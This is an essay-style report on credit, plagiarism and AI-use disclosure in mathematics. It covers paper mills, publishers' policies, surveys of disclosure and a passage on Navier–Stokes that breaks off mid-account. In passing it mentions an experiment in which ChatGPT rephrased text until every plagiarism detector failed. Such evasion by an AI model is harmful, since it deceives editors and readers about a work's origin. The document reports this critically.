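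He worries that "I may be overstating myself", not that he has robbed the model, which in his view has no career, no dignity and no claim to recognition. Nothing requires all the credit for a theorem to go to somebody, so the model's inability to receive credit doesn't entitle the author to it. If a mathematician found a proof in an unsigned notebook, she wouldn't become its discoverer just because nobody else came forward.

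Pai also considers the case for the author. She chose the questions, rejected bad answers and recognised the good one, so the result would not have appeared in that form without her. He compares her role to Steve Jobs's, whom the comedian Bill Burr mocked for telling other people what to invent. Pai thinks directing a search is real intellectual work, but not obviously the same as inventing what the search finds. The comparison favours Jobs over an author who doesn't mention the model, because iPhone buyers knew that Apple employed engineers, while readers of a mathematics paper can't see the chat.

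He also raises a deeper difficulty. If determinism is true, every human idea has causes outside the person who has it, such as teachers, accidents and earlier mathematics. We still credit Newton, so perhaps credit never required anyone to be the sole source of an idea. But this doesn't excuse an author who doesn't mention the model, because readers already know that Newton had an education and predecessors and can allow for them, whereas they can't allow for a model they don't know about.

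Pai concludes that researchers may not owe the model credit but may still owe readers disclosure, because without it readers may be wrong about where the work came from and how reliable it is.

### What people condemn

People who are not researchers seem to make similar judgments. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,705 participants in the United States. Participants read about Emma, an aspiring poet who submits a poem she got from a friend, ChatGPT or a little-known poetry blog. In the first three experiments, participants judged copying from the blog most harshly and saw little difference between copying from the friend and from ChatGPT.

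In the fourth experiment, the source either told Emma to use the poem however she liked or asked her not to share it. The fifth repeated this, but Emma applied to a private foundation that gave a small sum to every good entry and didn't announce the winners, so she beat no rivals and had no public audience. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (not at all immoral) to 7 (extremely immoral).

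| Source of the poem | Contest, permission given | Contest, permission refused | Private prize, permission given | Private prize, permission refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 4.04 | 5.88 | 3.96 | 6.09 |
| Blog | 4.39 | 6.02 | 5.11 | 6.21 |
| ChatGPT | 4.53 | 4.91 | 5.33 | 5.61 |

When a human refused permission, the ratings rose by between 1.1 and 2.1 points. When ChatGPT refused, they barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants apparently didn't think Emma could wrong ChatGPT, though they weren't asked why. They may not have seen it as an author, as able to give meaningful consent, or as something that plagiarism can harm. These results describe public opinion and don't show whether an AI system has interests.

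Yet participants still disapproved of passing off ChatGPT's poem as one's own. Their ratings stayed above the midpoint even when ChatGPT had given permission and there were no rivals. In the private version, they even judged it worse than passing off a poem by a willing friend. Brake and colleagues attribute this baseline disapproval mainly to Emma's undeserved benefit. They doubt that deception explains much of it, because participants in the third experiment were fairly lenient when Emma lied about how long a poem had taken her. But that is a much smaller lie than claiming to have written it, and they acknowledge that Emma still deceived the foundation. The experiments therefore can't really separate undeserved benefit from deception. Some participants may also have disapproved of anyone using ChatGPT for poetry, and mathematicians might judge a hidden lemma differently.

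### The bought paper

Paper mills are businesses that sell research papers, or authorship of them, to people who want publications. Eric Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoc at Yonsei University, cites an estimate that mills produce at least 2% of all research submissions. Those papers are often fake, but *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), a letter on the website Proofs and Prompts, warns of mills that would sell correct papers.

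Dolores-Cuenca describes how such a mill might work. One program learns to recognise important mathematical questions and produces a long list of them. Other programs attempt these questions and solve a small percentage. A further program formalises the proofs and discards any that fail. The company then sells each finished paper to a mathematician, who submits it under his own name. Dolores-Cuenca put this to experts at two conferences in 2026, hoping they would tell him it was impossible. Some thought it plausible within a few years, and they couldn't think of a way for journals to detect it.

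The papers would add to knowledge, but Dolores-Cuenca names fraudulent credit as the harm, which would affect hiring, promotion and grants, and make publications less credible. Peer review doesn't check whether the author bought the paper or even understands it, and software that detects AI writing is useless once the buyer has rewritten the text. A bad talk proves little, since the speaker may be nervous or speaking a second language.

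Giovanni Mongardi drew a more radical conclusion in a comment, which theHigherGeometer reposted on Mathstodon. Everyone condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer rewrites it and learns what it says. Some people accept giving a known question to a model, understanding the answer and writing it up. Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to tell the two apart, so nobody could claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves theorems.

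The obvious differences between the buyer and the author who used a model are small. The buyer pays for his theorem, but the other author probably pays for a subscription. Dolores-Cuenca's version involves no human ghostwriter, so neither author takes credit from a human source. The mill chose the buyer's question, but the author in Mongardi's example didn't think of hers either, because it was already known. An author who had formulated the problem herself, or steered the model through several failures, would have contributed something the buyer hasn't.

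Now suppose that both authors say where their theorems came from. The buyer writes that a company found his with AI and sold it to him, and that he has checked the proof. The other author writes that ChatGPT found hers. Neither has misled readers. Buying a theorem is unacceptable mainly because the buyer conceals the purchase, and an author who conceals a model's proof does much the same thing. The comparison is therefore a good argument for disclosing the use of a model, but not for avoiding models altogether.

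Mongardi's conclusion about authorship is too strong. Someone who worked out her own proof is still its author, even if readers can't tell who found it. But she may have trouble convincing anyone. If researchers often hide that a model found their proofs, hiring committees that can't tell the difference may discount every new theorem, including hers. Authors who didn't use a model therefore also have a reason to object to those who hide that they did.

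An author who silently uses a model may also be harder to catch than one who buys a paper, because sellers advertise papers, while typing a question into a chatbot leaves no advertisement. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) collected sellers' offers for more than 4,000 paper titles or topics from over 200 social media channels and matched them to 2,062 papers in the proceedings of 366 IEEE conferences. At one conference, the matched papers made up 23.51% of the total.

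In *Forget Plagiarism*, a 2025 editorial in the journal Bioethics, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Udo Schuklenk argue that plagiarism has become so hard to detect that we should abandon the concept. They call it "functionally obsolete", because anyone can have a model rephrase stolen text until the software stops flagging it. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT rephrased its own text until every detector the experimenters tried had failed. They may be right that universities can no longer enforce the rule reliably. But plagiarism is still wrong even when it is hard to prove, and they themselves still call people who plagiarise fraudsters.

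### Two papers, three hours apart

If two authors separately get the same proof from the same model, it is hard to say whether they have made one discovery or two. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a case from quantum cryptography. Unclonable encryption relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It prevents someone who intercepts a message from splitting it into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019, but the known methods were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions.

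Seyoon Ragavan, a PhD student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard somebody raise the problem at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Ragavan gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system that by default runs four AI agents in parallel. He let it work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of UC Santa Barbara, ran the same model inside a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper to a preprint server at 10:35 one morning, and Ragavan submitted his paper three hours and 18 minutes later. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas.

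The discoveries were independent in one sense. Neither paper was public when Yao-Ting Lin, a doctoral student who knew both teams, noticed the overlap, so neither team could have copied the other. Helgesson and Eriksson hold that people who independently write the same thing have not plagiarised. The two teams have since discussed merging their papers.

But when two people find the same proof separately, mathematicians also take this as evidence that each had the ability to find it. That inference is much weaker if both used the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the model can find the idea, and that if it can, any competent team has a 90% chance of getting it out. Each team then starts with a 9% chance of success, but once one team has succeeded, the other's chance rises to 90%. If the two teams had worked independently without a model, each with a 9%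 chance, the second team's chance would have stayed at 9%. Human rivals are never completely independent, since they read the same papers, but when two teams succeed with one model, the coincidence mostly reflects what the model can do. Ananth had expected something like this coincidence because "everybody has access to" the model.

If both teams had left out the model, the omission would have done more damage than usual. Readers would have seen two groups solve a problem within hours of each other and might have admired both. They might also have suspected a leak and accused one group of stealing from the other. By naming the model, the two teams explained the coincidence and protected each other from such accusations.

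The model's idea wasn't entirely new either. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the scheme somewhere. Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The new work added a proof that the construction offered the stronger security that researchers wanted.

A student without access to a strong model is at an unfair disadvantage whether or not her rivals disclose that they used one. Broadbent worries about "haves and have-nots", and says that AI can now do the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students.

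### If theorems had no owners

Some mathematicians think people should care less about who owns a theorem. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on mathematics and AI with over 3,000 signatories, lists as a value of mathematics that specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. Gowers attended the workshop that produced the declaration but didn't sign it, and he explains why in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves problems by itself and has its proofs checked by computer. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for, and he sees no reason to call such results undesirable. He notes that most stars have no name and suggests that theorems without owners might be no more of a problem.

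In another of Gowers's examples, Person A gets a model to solve an important open problem with a single prompt. Person B works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks we will want B to get most of the credit. That credit would be more like the gratitude people feel towards someone who writes a beautiful textbook than admiration for talent or speed. This fits his main worry that mathematical literature could keep growing while the community of people who understand it disappears.

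If credit moved from A to B, A would have less reason to hide the model, since finding a proof would no longer bring him much credit. But B might then be tempted to hide a model's help with the explanation. Gowers himself asks why a future model couldn't write the ideal textbook, and if it could, readers would want to know whether B had written the explanation or copied it from a model.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, cares even less about who finds a proof. In *AI and Mathematics*, Juhász (2026) argues that research should aim to add to public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. He imagines cancer researchers who value running experiments so much that they turn down a cure AI could find in weeks. He thinks anyone who wants to reserve problems for humans should explain what the public gains from it.

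But he also wants to separate the debate about competition from the need for proper attribution. Mathematicians can welcome a proof from any source and still want to know where it came from. He suggests that people may go on valuing human proofs as they value handcrafted goods. If so, honesty about origins would matter more, because handmade furniture sells for more only if buyers trust the label.

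In a related argument, Savulescu and Schuklenk say that it doesn't matter for the growth of knowledge whether a human or a model produced a result, and they think using models might even be morally required. But they think it does matter when deciding whom to praise, promote or fund, because those decisions depend on what the person did. A mathematician could therefore agree with Juhász about the purpose of research and still think that an author who didn't mention the model had cheated the committee that hired her.

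Leaving out the model misleads readers only because they assume that the people named on a paper found its results. In 2011 Sadler considered whether new technologies might force academics to give up their ideas of authorship and originality, though she went on to defend the ordinary objections to plagiarism. If readers stopped assuming that authors had found their own theorems, an author who didn't mention a model would no longer deceive anyone, but one who falsely claimed to have worked alone still would. Gowers writes that ownership of results still matters at the moment, and he is very much in favour of people trying to credit the mathematical ideas that AI may have used.

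## What authors should disclose, and what they disclose now

Readers still assume that mathematicians found the theorems in their own papers, so an author who got one from a model has to tell them. It is less clear how much detail she has to give. In 2026, conferences, publishers and mathematicians wrote or rewrote many rules on AI disclosure, meaning a paper's statement of which AI systems the authors used, for which parts and in what role. Most of the rules call for some disclosure, but they differ on which kinds of help need to be disclosed.

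### What the rules ask for

The statement with the broadest support among mathematicians is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). A working group published it on 2 June, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It recommends that papers include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", covering language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. An author who used ChatGPT to find a proof and Lean to check it would mention both.

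The Declaration goes further than most rules when a model doesn't name the source of an idea. Because automated tools often fail to attribute ideas properly, it asks authors for a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. If they can't attribute something satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. If a paper notes that the origin of Lemma 4 is unknown, the hypothetical Smith still gets no credit for her 1975 idea, but readers learn that somebody may deserve credit, and a specialist who recognises the trick will know that the author wants to hear about it.

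The working group also wants credit to stay with humans rather than automated systems. This conflicts slightly with disclosure, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams's statement that Claude "discovered the algorithm" for 3SUM is exemplary disclosure but also looks a lot like credit. An author can probably satisfy both recommendations by describing what the model did without thanking it.

The Declaration is voluntary, but machine-learning conferences have firmer rules. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, rejects any 2027 submission that lacks an AI Use Statement, and authors who used no generative AI must say so. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, also requires a section on AI. Authors must disclose if a model formulated a mathematical claim, provided "critical ingredients" for proving one, or helped to write the proof. ICLR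 only recommends that they disclose brainstorming and help with finding literature.

These lists give sensible results for the researcher whose estimate was too weak. If the model named a published paper, she could leave the model out. If it gave her the trick without a source, or proved the whole theorem, she would have to mention the model. Hints are harder to classify. Aaronson was arguably brainstorming when GPT-5 suggested a function to him, and the suggestion became a critical ingredient only once the proof worked.

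The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, used to require authors to disclose any content they had created with generative AI, including text, and to include a disclosure if they were unsure (ACM, 2023). Its current policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, no longer requires them to disclose help with writing. Instead, they must describe in the methods section any use of AI in the research that bears directly on the conclusions. This is an improvement for questions of credit, because where a result came from matters much more than who polished the sentences. Some ACM conferences specify which uses authors must disclose. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) includes generating ideas in its list for that conference, which deals with fairness and accountability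 in computing.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, provides a template for disclosing AI use for 2027. Authors name the tool, briefly describe what it did, list the sections it materially affected, and confirm that they verified the correctness and originality of everything. Huiberts objects that the form is titled "AI methodology" but records only that somebody used a tool.

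Publishers have to write rules that cover every discipline, which causes problems for mathematics. *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, a press release from 10 September 2026, sorts uses of AI by risk. Improving the language carries little risk, suggesting methods or helping to interpret results requires more oversight and transparency, and using AI to generate conclusions is forbidden. In mathematics the conclusion is a theorem, so read literally, the policy might seem to ban any proof a model found, however openly the author reports it. Springer Nature probably means to stop AI from replacing accountable human judgement, which an author still exercises by checking every line of the proof.

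Asiacrypt, a cryptology conference, requires in its *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* that a paper represent the authors' own novel contributions and not be "primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities". An author who reports that a model found the whole proof may therefore disqualify a paper that would have been reviewed if she had said nothing.

Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* comes closest to addressing Smith's problem. It applies the publisher's plagiarism policy to AI-generated content and tells authors not to present other people's ideas without acknowledgement or permission. Smith's idea is still hers after passing through a model, but an author can follow this rule only if they know the idea came from Smith.

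Who sees the disclosure also matters. In September 2025 the publishers' association STM issued *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation*, which publishers can use to decide which uses authors must declare. The recommendations let each publisher choose whether authors declare these uses at submission or in the published paper. If only the editor sees the declaration, readers will still believe that the author found the proof.

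Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a public server, before submitting them to a journal. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output (statement reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). The ban covers unchecked output whether or not the author disclosed using a model, so it doesn't apply to an author who thoroughly checks a model's proof but hides where it came from.

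### 152 papers in one week

De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at what mathematicians actually disclose. He is a professor at Ghent University, and he opened every new paper that appeared from Monday 14 to Friday 18 September 2026 in the two arXiv categories closest to his own research. He found these statements:

| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
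|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

More than a third of the papers disclose using AI for the mathematics. De Bie thinks the real share is probably higher, and he is almost certainly right, because the disclosed share is accurate only if none of the 85 papers without a disclosure used AI for the mathematics.

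These figures don't show how much higher the true share is. Of the 67 papers with a statement, 53 (79%) reported mathematical use. If the 85 papers without a statement used AI for mathematics at the same rate, about 67 of them did so without disclosing it, and the total would be about 120 of 152 papers. But authors who write a statement may differ from those who don't. Those who used no AI may see nothing to report, which would make the estimate of 67 undisclosed uses too high. It could also be too low, because authors who relied most on a model have the most to lose by admitting it. AI may have contributed to the mathematics of as few as 35% of the papers, if none of the 85 used it, or as many as 91%, if all of them did.

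The table also groups very different kinds of help in one row. Using a model to look for counterexamples and using it to prove the main theorem both count as using AI for mathematics.

De Bie then emailed every paper's authors, around 300 people, and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. One reported that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their PhD thesis and another of their papers. We can't infer much from the replies about the papers without a statement, because people who answer such an email are probably more willing to disclose than people who ignore it.

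Some researchers may not disclose their AI use simply because they don't know what to disclose. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,600 researchers from many disciplines, in which 74% were unclear about what they should disclose. One respondent admitted to making sure that their AI use was undetectable "as I'm not sure what to disclose". Only 36% kept records of their AI use. The others may find it hard to write an accurate disclosure, because after several months of chats it is easy to forget where each idea came from.

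De Bie gives more specific advice than most publishers do. He says authors should state which models they used, for which theorems or lemmas, and for what kind of work, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous because it could mean checking a proof or checking the English. He also wants authors to disclose money from AI companies and early access to their models. Maximilian Kaipel's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX available on CTAN, makes some of this easier by linking each disclosure to a numbered lemma or theorem.

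The mathematician Alice Barbora Tumpach wants authors to report their circumstances as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she proposes a "resources disclosure" in every paper and puts one at the top of her own post. There she says that she holds a temporary position, lives on a competitive scholarship and has no professional AI account. A hiring committee could use this information, because it can learn more about a candidate from a theorem if the candidate had no strong model than if they had several. The disclosure is also more personal than anything journals now ask for, and some authors would reasonably refuse to make it.

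The proportion of papers without an AI statement may soon fall in journals, though perhaps not on arXiv. Springer has told the editorial board of a journal De Bie serves that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

### Kretschmer's case for compulsory disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosures. He had long favoured disclosure, but came to see it as urgent while serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a top algorithms conference whose submission deadline coincided with the release of GPT-5.6.

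SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer reviewed, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Six of those were so obviously bad that he didn't need to send them to outside experts, but the other six were harder to detect. He suspects that papers like these explain the surge. The numbers are roughly consistent with that, since a 50% excess means a third of all submissions were surplus, and 12 out of 42 is 29%. But this is only one reviewer's sample, and he had to judge for himself which papers relied on AI.

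Experts gave one of the harder papers good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. SODA guarantees only that its committee will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. Mathematicians trust published proofs because somebody could check them, but the possibility of checking protects nobody if referees stop reading on page ten. If a note had said that a model wrote the proofs in the later sections, the experts would have known where to look. This is probably the best reason in his essay for giving referees the details.

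Another group of authors confirmed in their rebuttal that they had never read their own submission. They wanted to see whether a paper written entirely by language models could get past human referees, and they planned to train their system on the referees' comments. A stricter disclosure rule would probably not have made them honest, but it might have made their paper easier to reject, because a committee can act on a false statement without first refuting forty pages of mathematics.

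SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule was too vague to be of any use, authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few of those who obeyed it gave enough detail to help. He takes this as evidence that disclosure rules need to be precise and that committees need to enforce them, though he doesn't claim that disclosure would solve every problem. A sceptic could conclude instead that disclosure rules don't work. Kretschmer's experience isn't enough to tell which view is right, because SODA hasn't yet tried a precise rule.

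His own essay begins with the sort of disclosure he wants. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, to search for legal precedents, to find words whose meaning he knew but which he couldn't remember, and to help with the bibliography. He wrote all of the text himself.

### Why some researchers object

In Oxford University Press's survey, 44% of researchers worried that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that admitting to AI help will make reviewers suspicious of a paper before they read it, and that reviewers will also suspect that authors who deny using AI are lying. He cites experiments in which readers rated creative writing less favourably when they believed AI had helped to write it.

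Turner points out that this wasn't a study of peer review. People may value a poem partly because a person felt something while writing it, but the truth of a lemma doesn't depend on what its author felt. The survey measured researchers' fears rather than what happens to them. So there is decent evidence that disclosure lowers readers' opinion of some kinds of writing, but very little about how it affects the reception of a mathematics paper.

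A committee that thinks less of an author's ingenuity after learning that a model found her proof has corrected a mistake. But a referee who thinks less of the theorem, or looks for an excuse to reject the paper, penalizes the author for being honest, while a rival who kept quiet avoids the penalty. The preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that journals regulate what authors disclose but neglect how reviewers interpret it. It proposes explicit protection from penalties, guidance on how to read disclosures, different treatment for different kinds of AI use, and a special channel for complaints. Editors could also withhold the disclosure until referees had given a first opinion, but until then referees couldn't use it to decide which proofs to check, as Kretschmer would want them to.

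Turner also objects that nobody can say where disclosure should begin. Fixing a typo doesn't need a declaration and generating a whole discussion section surely does, but reasonable people will disagree about the cases in between, such as shortening a sentence, tightening an argument or suggesting a new one. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) is a blog post by a general co-chair of a 2027 conference on recommender systems, who discloses at the end that AI wrote most of it. He adds that authors may not know when they are using AI, because programming editors, search engines and spreadsheets now contain it. He expects that in ten years "we used AI" will sound as silly as declaring the use of Excel.

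These are good objections to disclosing every use of AI, and the ACM has in effect accepted them for writing, but they are much weaker for ideas. The co-chair still wants authors to report whatever affects how others interpret or reproduce a result. Turner agrees with the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which requires no AI disclosures but expects the methods section to cover AI used to conduct the research. In mathematics, having a model find the key step of a proof comes about as close as anything to using AI to conduct research. If a hint from a model is a borderline case, an author can ask whether, without a disclosure, readers would credit her with something she didn't think of. This test will leave some cases unsettled, as does the existing custom for deciding whether to thank a colleague for a remark.

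Naming the model raises a different worry, because every paper that credits ChatGPT with a lemma is free advertising for OpenAI. Guo would avoid this by using labels such as counterexample search, proof repair or formalisation instead. De Bie wants the model named, but some of the authors who replied to him refused to say which one they had used. De Bie seems to be right, because "proof repair" could involve anything from a free chatbot to an internal model that its developer lends to a few chosen mathematicians. Without knowing which, readers can't tell what a result cost or whether a student could have got it too. An author who dislikes the publicity can describe the model's function in the text and put its name, version and date in a footnote.

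Finally, Turner thinks that no one can enforce disclosure. A detector may flag text that a model wrote, but it can't tell that an author asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence herself. Only honest authors end up having to explain themselves, because dishonest ones can leave the box blank. He is right about detection, but journals can't detect an uncredited hint from a colleague either, and nobody concludes that authors may keep quiet about it. A rule can also require authors who used no model to say so, as AISTATS's does. An author who wants to hide her use of a model then has to lie in print, and many people who would happily omit a fact will hesitate to do that.

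### Should authors publish the transcript?

Readers have to take an author's disclosure on trust unless they can check it against the transcript of her exchange with the model. Mossel wants the transcript published along with the training code, the training data and the model. He argues that without these, nobody could refute the claim that the model reasoned its way to the result, so the claim isn't scientific. An author who used ChatGPT or Claude can publish only the transcript, because the developers don't release the rest. She may also be unable to repeat what she did, since developers continually update their models.

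A transcript can show who first wrote down the decisive formula, whether the author asked for sources, and how the model replied. It would also show hints, such as the notes that Vassilevska Williams gave to two public models. But it can't show whether the model recalled an idea or derived it, and it leaves out whatever happened outside the conversation. If an author thought about a problem for a year before typing her first prompt, the transcript may make it look as if she contributed only a question.

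Mossel points out that publishing a single chat may not be enough to show where an idea came from, because many models keep summaries of earlier chats. Suppose a researcher explains a half-finished idea to a model on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday, where the model suggests the finished version. If she publishes only Tuesday's chat, the model will seem to have produced the idea unprompted, and she may believe this herself.

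Authors can also choose which attempts to publish. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a proof in any one session, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent sessions will succeed. A reader who sees only the successful session will think the model far more reliable than it is. Mossel notes that researchers are less likely to report failures, which makes AI look more useful than it may be. Huiberts asks authors to report how many times they tried each model, what percentage of the sessions produced the key ideas, the cost, the hints they gave, and whether the model could correctly name the origin of its ideas afterwards. She also wants all the raw transcripts.

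Publishing everything has real drawbacks. A chat may contain the plan for the author's next paper, or an unpublished conjecture that a colleague never agreed to make public. Researchers who know that strangers will read their chats may also stop asking naive questions, which are often the useful ones. Some records are also too long for most people to read. The 16 million tokens of the 3SUM session are very roughly 12 million words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 100 days. Readers could still search such a record for a name or a formula.

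Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a brief record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped, including the choice of what to study. Others could then check those choices. This would help the many researchers who keep no records now, and it would be less intrusive than a transcript. But researchers would write the record themselves, so readers couldn't tell from it whether they had misremembered or lied. The recommender-systems co-chair, by contrast, wants logs of prompts, settings, retrieved papers, failed runs and discarded results. He has automated laboratories in mind, where software keeps such logs anyway. The same requirement would be excessive for someone who asked a chatbot about one lemma.

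What an author should publish depends on what she claims. If she reports that a model found a theorem with no human help, or that she found it and the model only checked the algebra, the transcripts are the evidence for her claim, so she should publish all of them and say if she removed anything private. If the model supplied only a single trick, it is usually enough to publish the exchange in which the trick first appeared and the number of attempts. In either case she should keep the full record, because a dispute may start years later, when somebody recognises the idea.

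### Model disclosures for the four cases

Suppose again that a researcher is stuck on a lemma and asks a model for help. If the model names a paper that contains what she needs, she must cite the paper and can mention the model in a sentence:

> GPT-5.6 Sol directed me to Smith (1975), which contains the estimate I use in Lemma 4. I have read the paper and checked that the estimate applies here. I used no AI for the rest of the mathematics.

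If the model gives her the trick without a source, she can't know whether it is new or comes from a paper she has failed to find. Her first version therefore has to read the same in both cases, and it shouldn't claim that the trick is new:

> GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the substitution in the proof of Lemma 4 in September 2026, after I explained why my own estimate was too weak. The model named no source when I asked for one. I searched two databases and consulted a specialist without finding an earlier use, but one may exist, and I would be glad to hear of it.

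If the trick is new, this statement can stand. If a reader later finds it in Smith's paper, the author should correct the attribution and follow the trail that Smith's name opens up, which leads to García's objection:

> The substitution in Lemma 4 is due to Smith (1975). I learned it from GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not name her, and the first version of this paper did not cite her. I have checked that the error García (1978) found in Smith's paper does not affect Lemma 4.

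When the model proves the whole theorem, readers also need to know what the author did, and the statement belongs on the first page:

> GPT-5.6 Sol found the proof of Theorem 1, including Lemma 4. I chose the problem and ran six sessions, one of which succeeded. My only mathematical hint was to try induction on the dimension. I searched for earlier versions of the argument and found none. I checked every step and rewrote the proof, and I take responsibility for it. The supplementary files contain the transcripts of all six sessions, from which I removed a colleague's unpublished conjecture.

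## Whether developers may learn from researchers' unpublished conversations

An author may remove a colleague's unpublished conjecture from a transcript before publication, but the developer has already received it. The developer also has the author's drafts, failed attempts and ideas she has shown to nobody else. If the developer's staff later announce a result that depends on one of those ideas, she loses credit much as the hypothetical Smith did, but she has no published paper to show that the idea was hers.

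### How a conversation could help a later result

Someone at the company could read a researcher's unpublished conversation. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the published terms and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five developers reserve the right to have people read conversations. They mostly want this for quality and safety checks, but a mathematician on the staff who opened the right chat could pick up an idea in minutes. The developer may log who opens each conversation, but the user won't normally see that log. Christakis recommends notifying users when someone escalates their conversation for review, or giving them a log of who had access.

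A model could also retrieve the conversation while working on the problem, as it would a web page, but only if the developer had connected it to stored chats. The record of the run would then contain the request and the retrieved text. This route is probably the easiest to rule out, because the developer can search that record for passages from the user's drafts.

Training is harder to rule out, partly because developers can train on conversations in several ways. They can train a model to predict the text of a chat, or reward the kinds of answers that users rated highly. They can also turn users' questions into exercises for a later model, which may then get better at a problem because a researcher asked about it, even if it was never trained on her argument. The developer should know which datasets it used, but finding her draft in one of them wouldn't prove that the draft affected the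 result. She could plant an invented term in her chats and check whether later models can reproduce it. If they couldn't, she would have learned little, because a model might learn a technique without the words around it.

A rumour can help a developer that has no access to the conversation. Suppose a company values the publicity from solving a famous problem at $50 million and an attempt costs $5 million, so that trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. News that a rival's model has solved the problem could easily raise the company's estimate from 2% to 30%. Evidence that the rumour prompted the attempt would be in emails, and in the date and wording of the first prompt. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. He asks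 whether the same has become true of mathematics.

### The problem and the people who opened the route

Willison was writing about a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the incompressible fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the Millennium Prize problems. One is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force, while proving C or D would show that it can blow up under a smooth force.

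If any force is allowed, blowup is easy. One can write down a flow that blows up and rearrange the equation to find the force that would cause it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

But this force will normally blow up too. To solve version C, the terms on the right must become enormous and still cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth.

Diego Córdoba, in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed an approach to this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes it as an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, which together form a "cascade" that blows up. By 2023 they had used it to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations with ν = 0), but the total force from the combined layers was not smooth.

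Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year trying to fix that, using Claude and Codex, in what Buckmaster calls a purely personal collaboration. They made slow progress for most of that time, but on 15 August 2026 they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids with buoyancy. They verified the Euler proof in Lean a week later. Buckmaster said that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read", so they planned to spend some weeks making it readable.

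When they published, Buckmaster wrote that the basic idea belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for it. Neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa had relied on AI.

### From a rumour to a proof in 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. They ran it as groups of agents, which are copies of the model that exchange messages and divide up the work. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others tried C and D.

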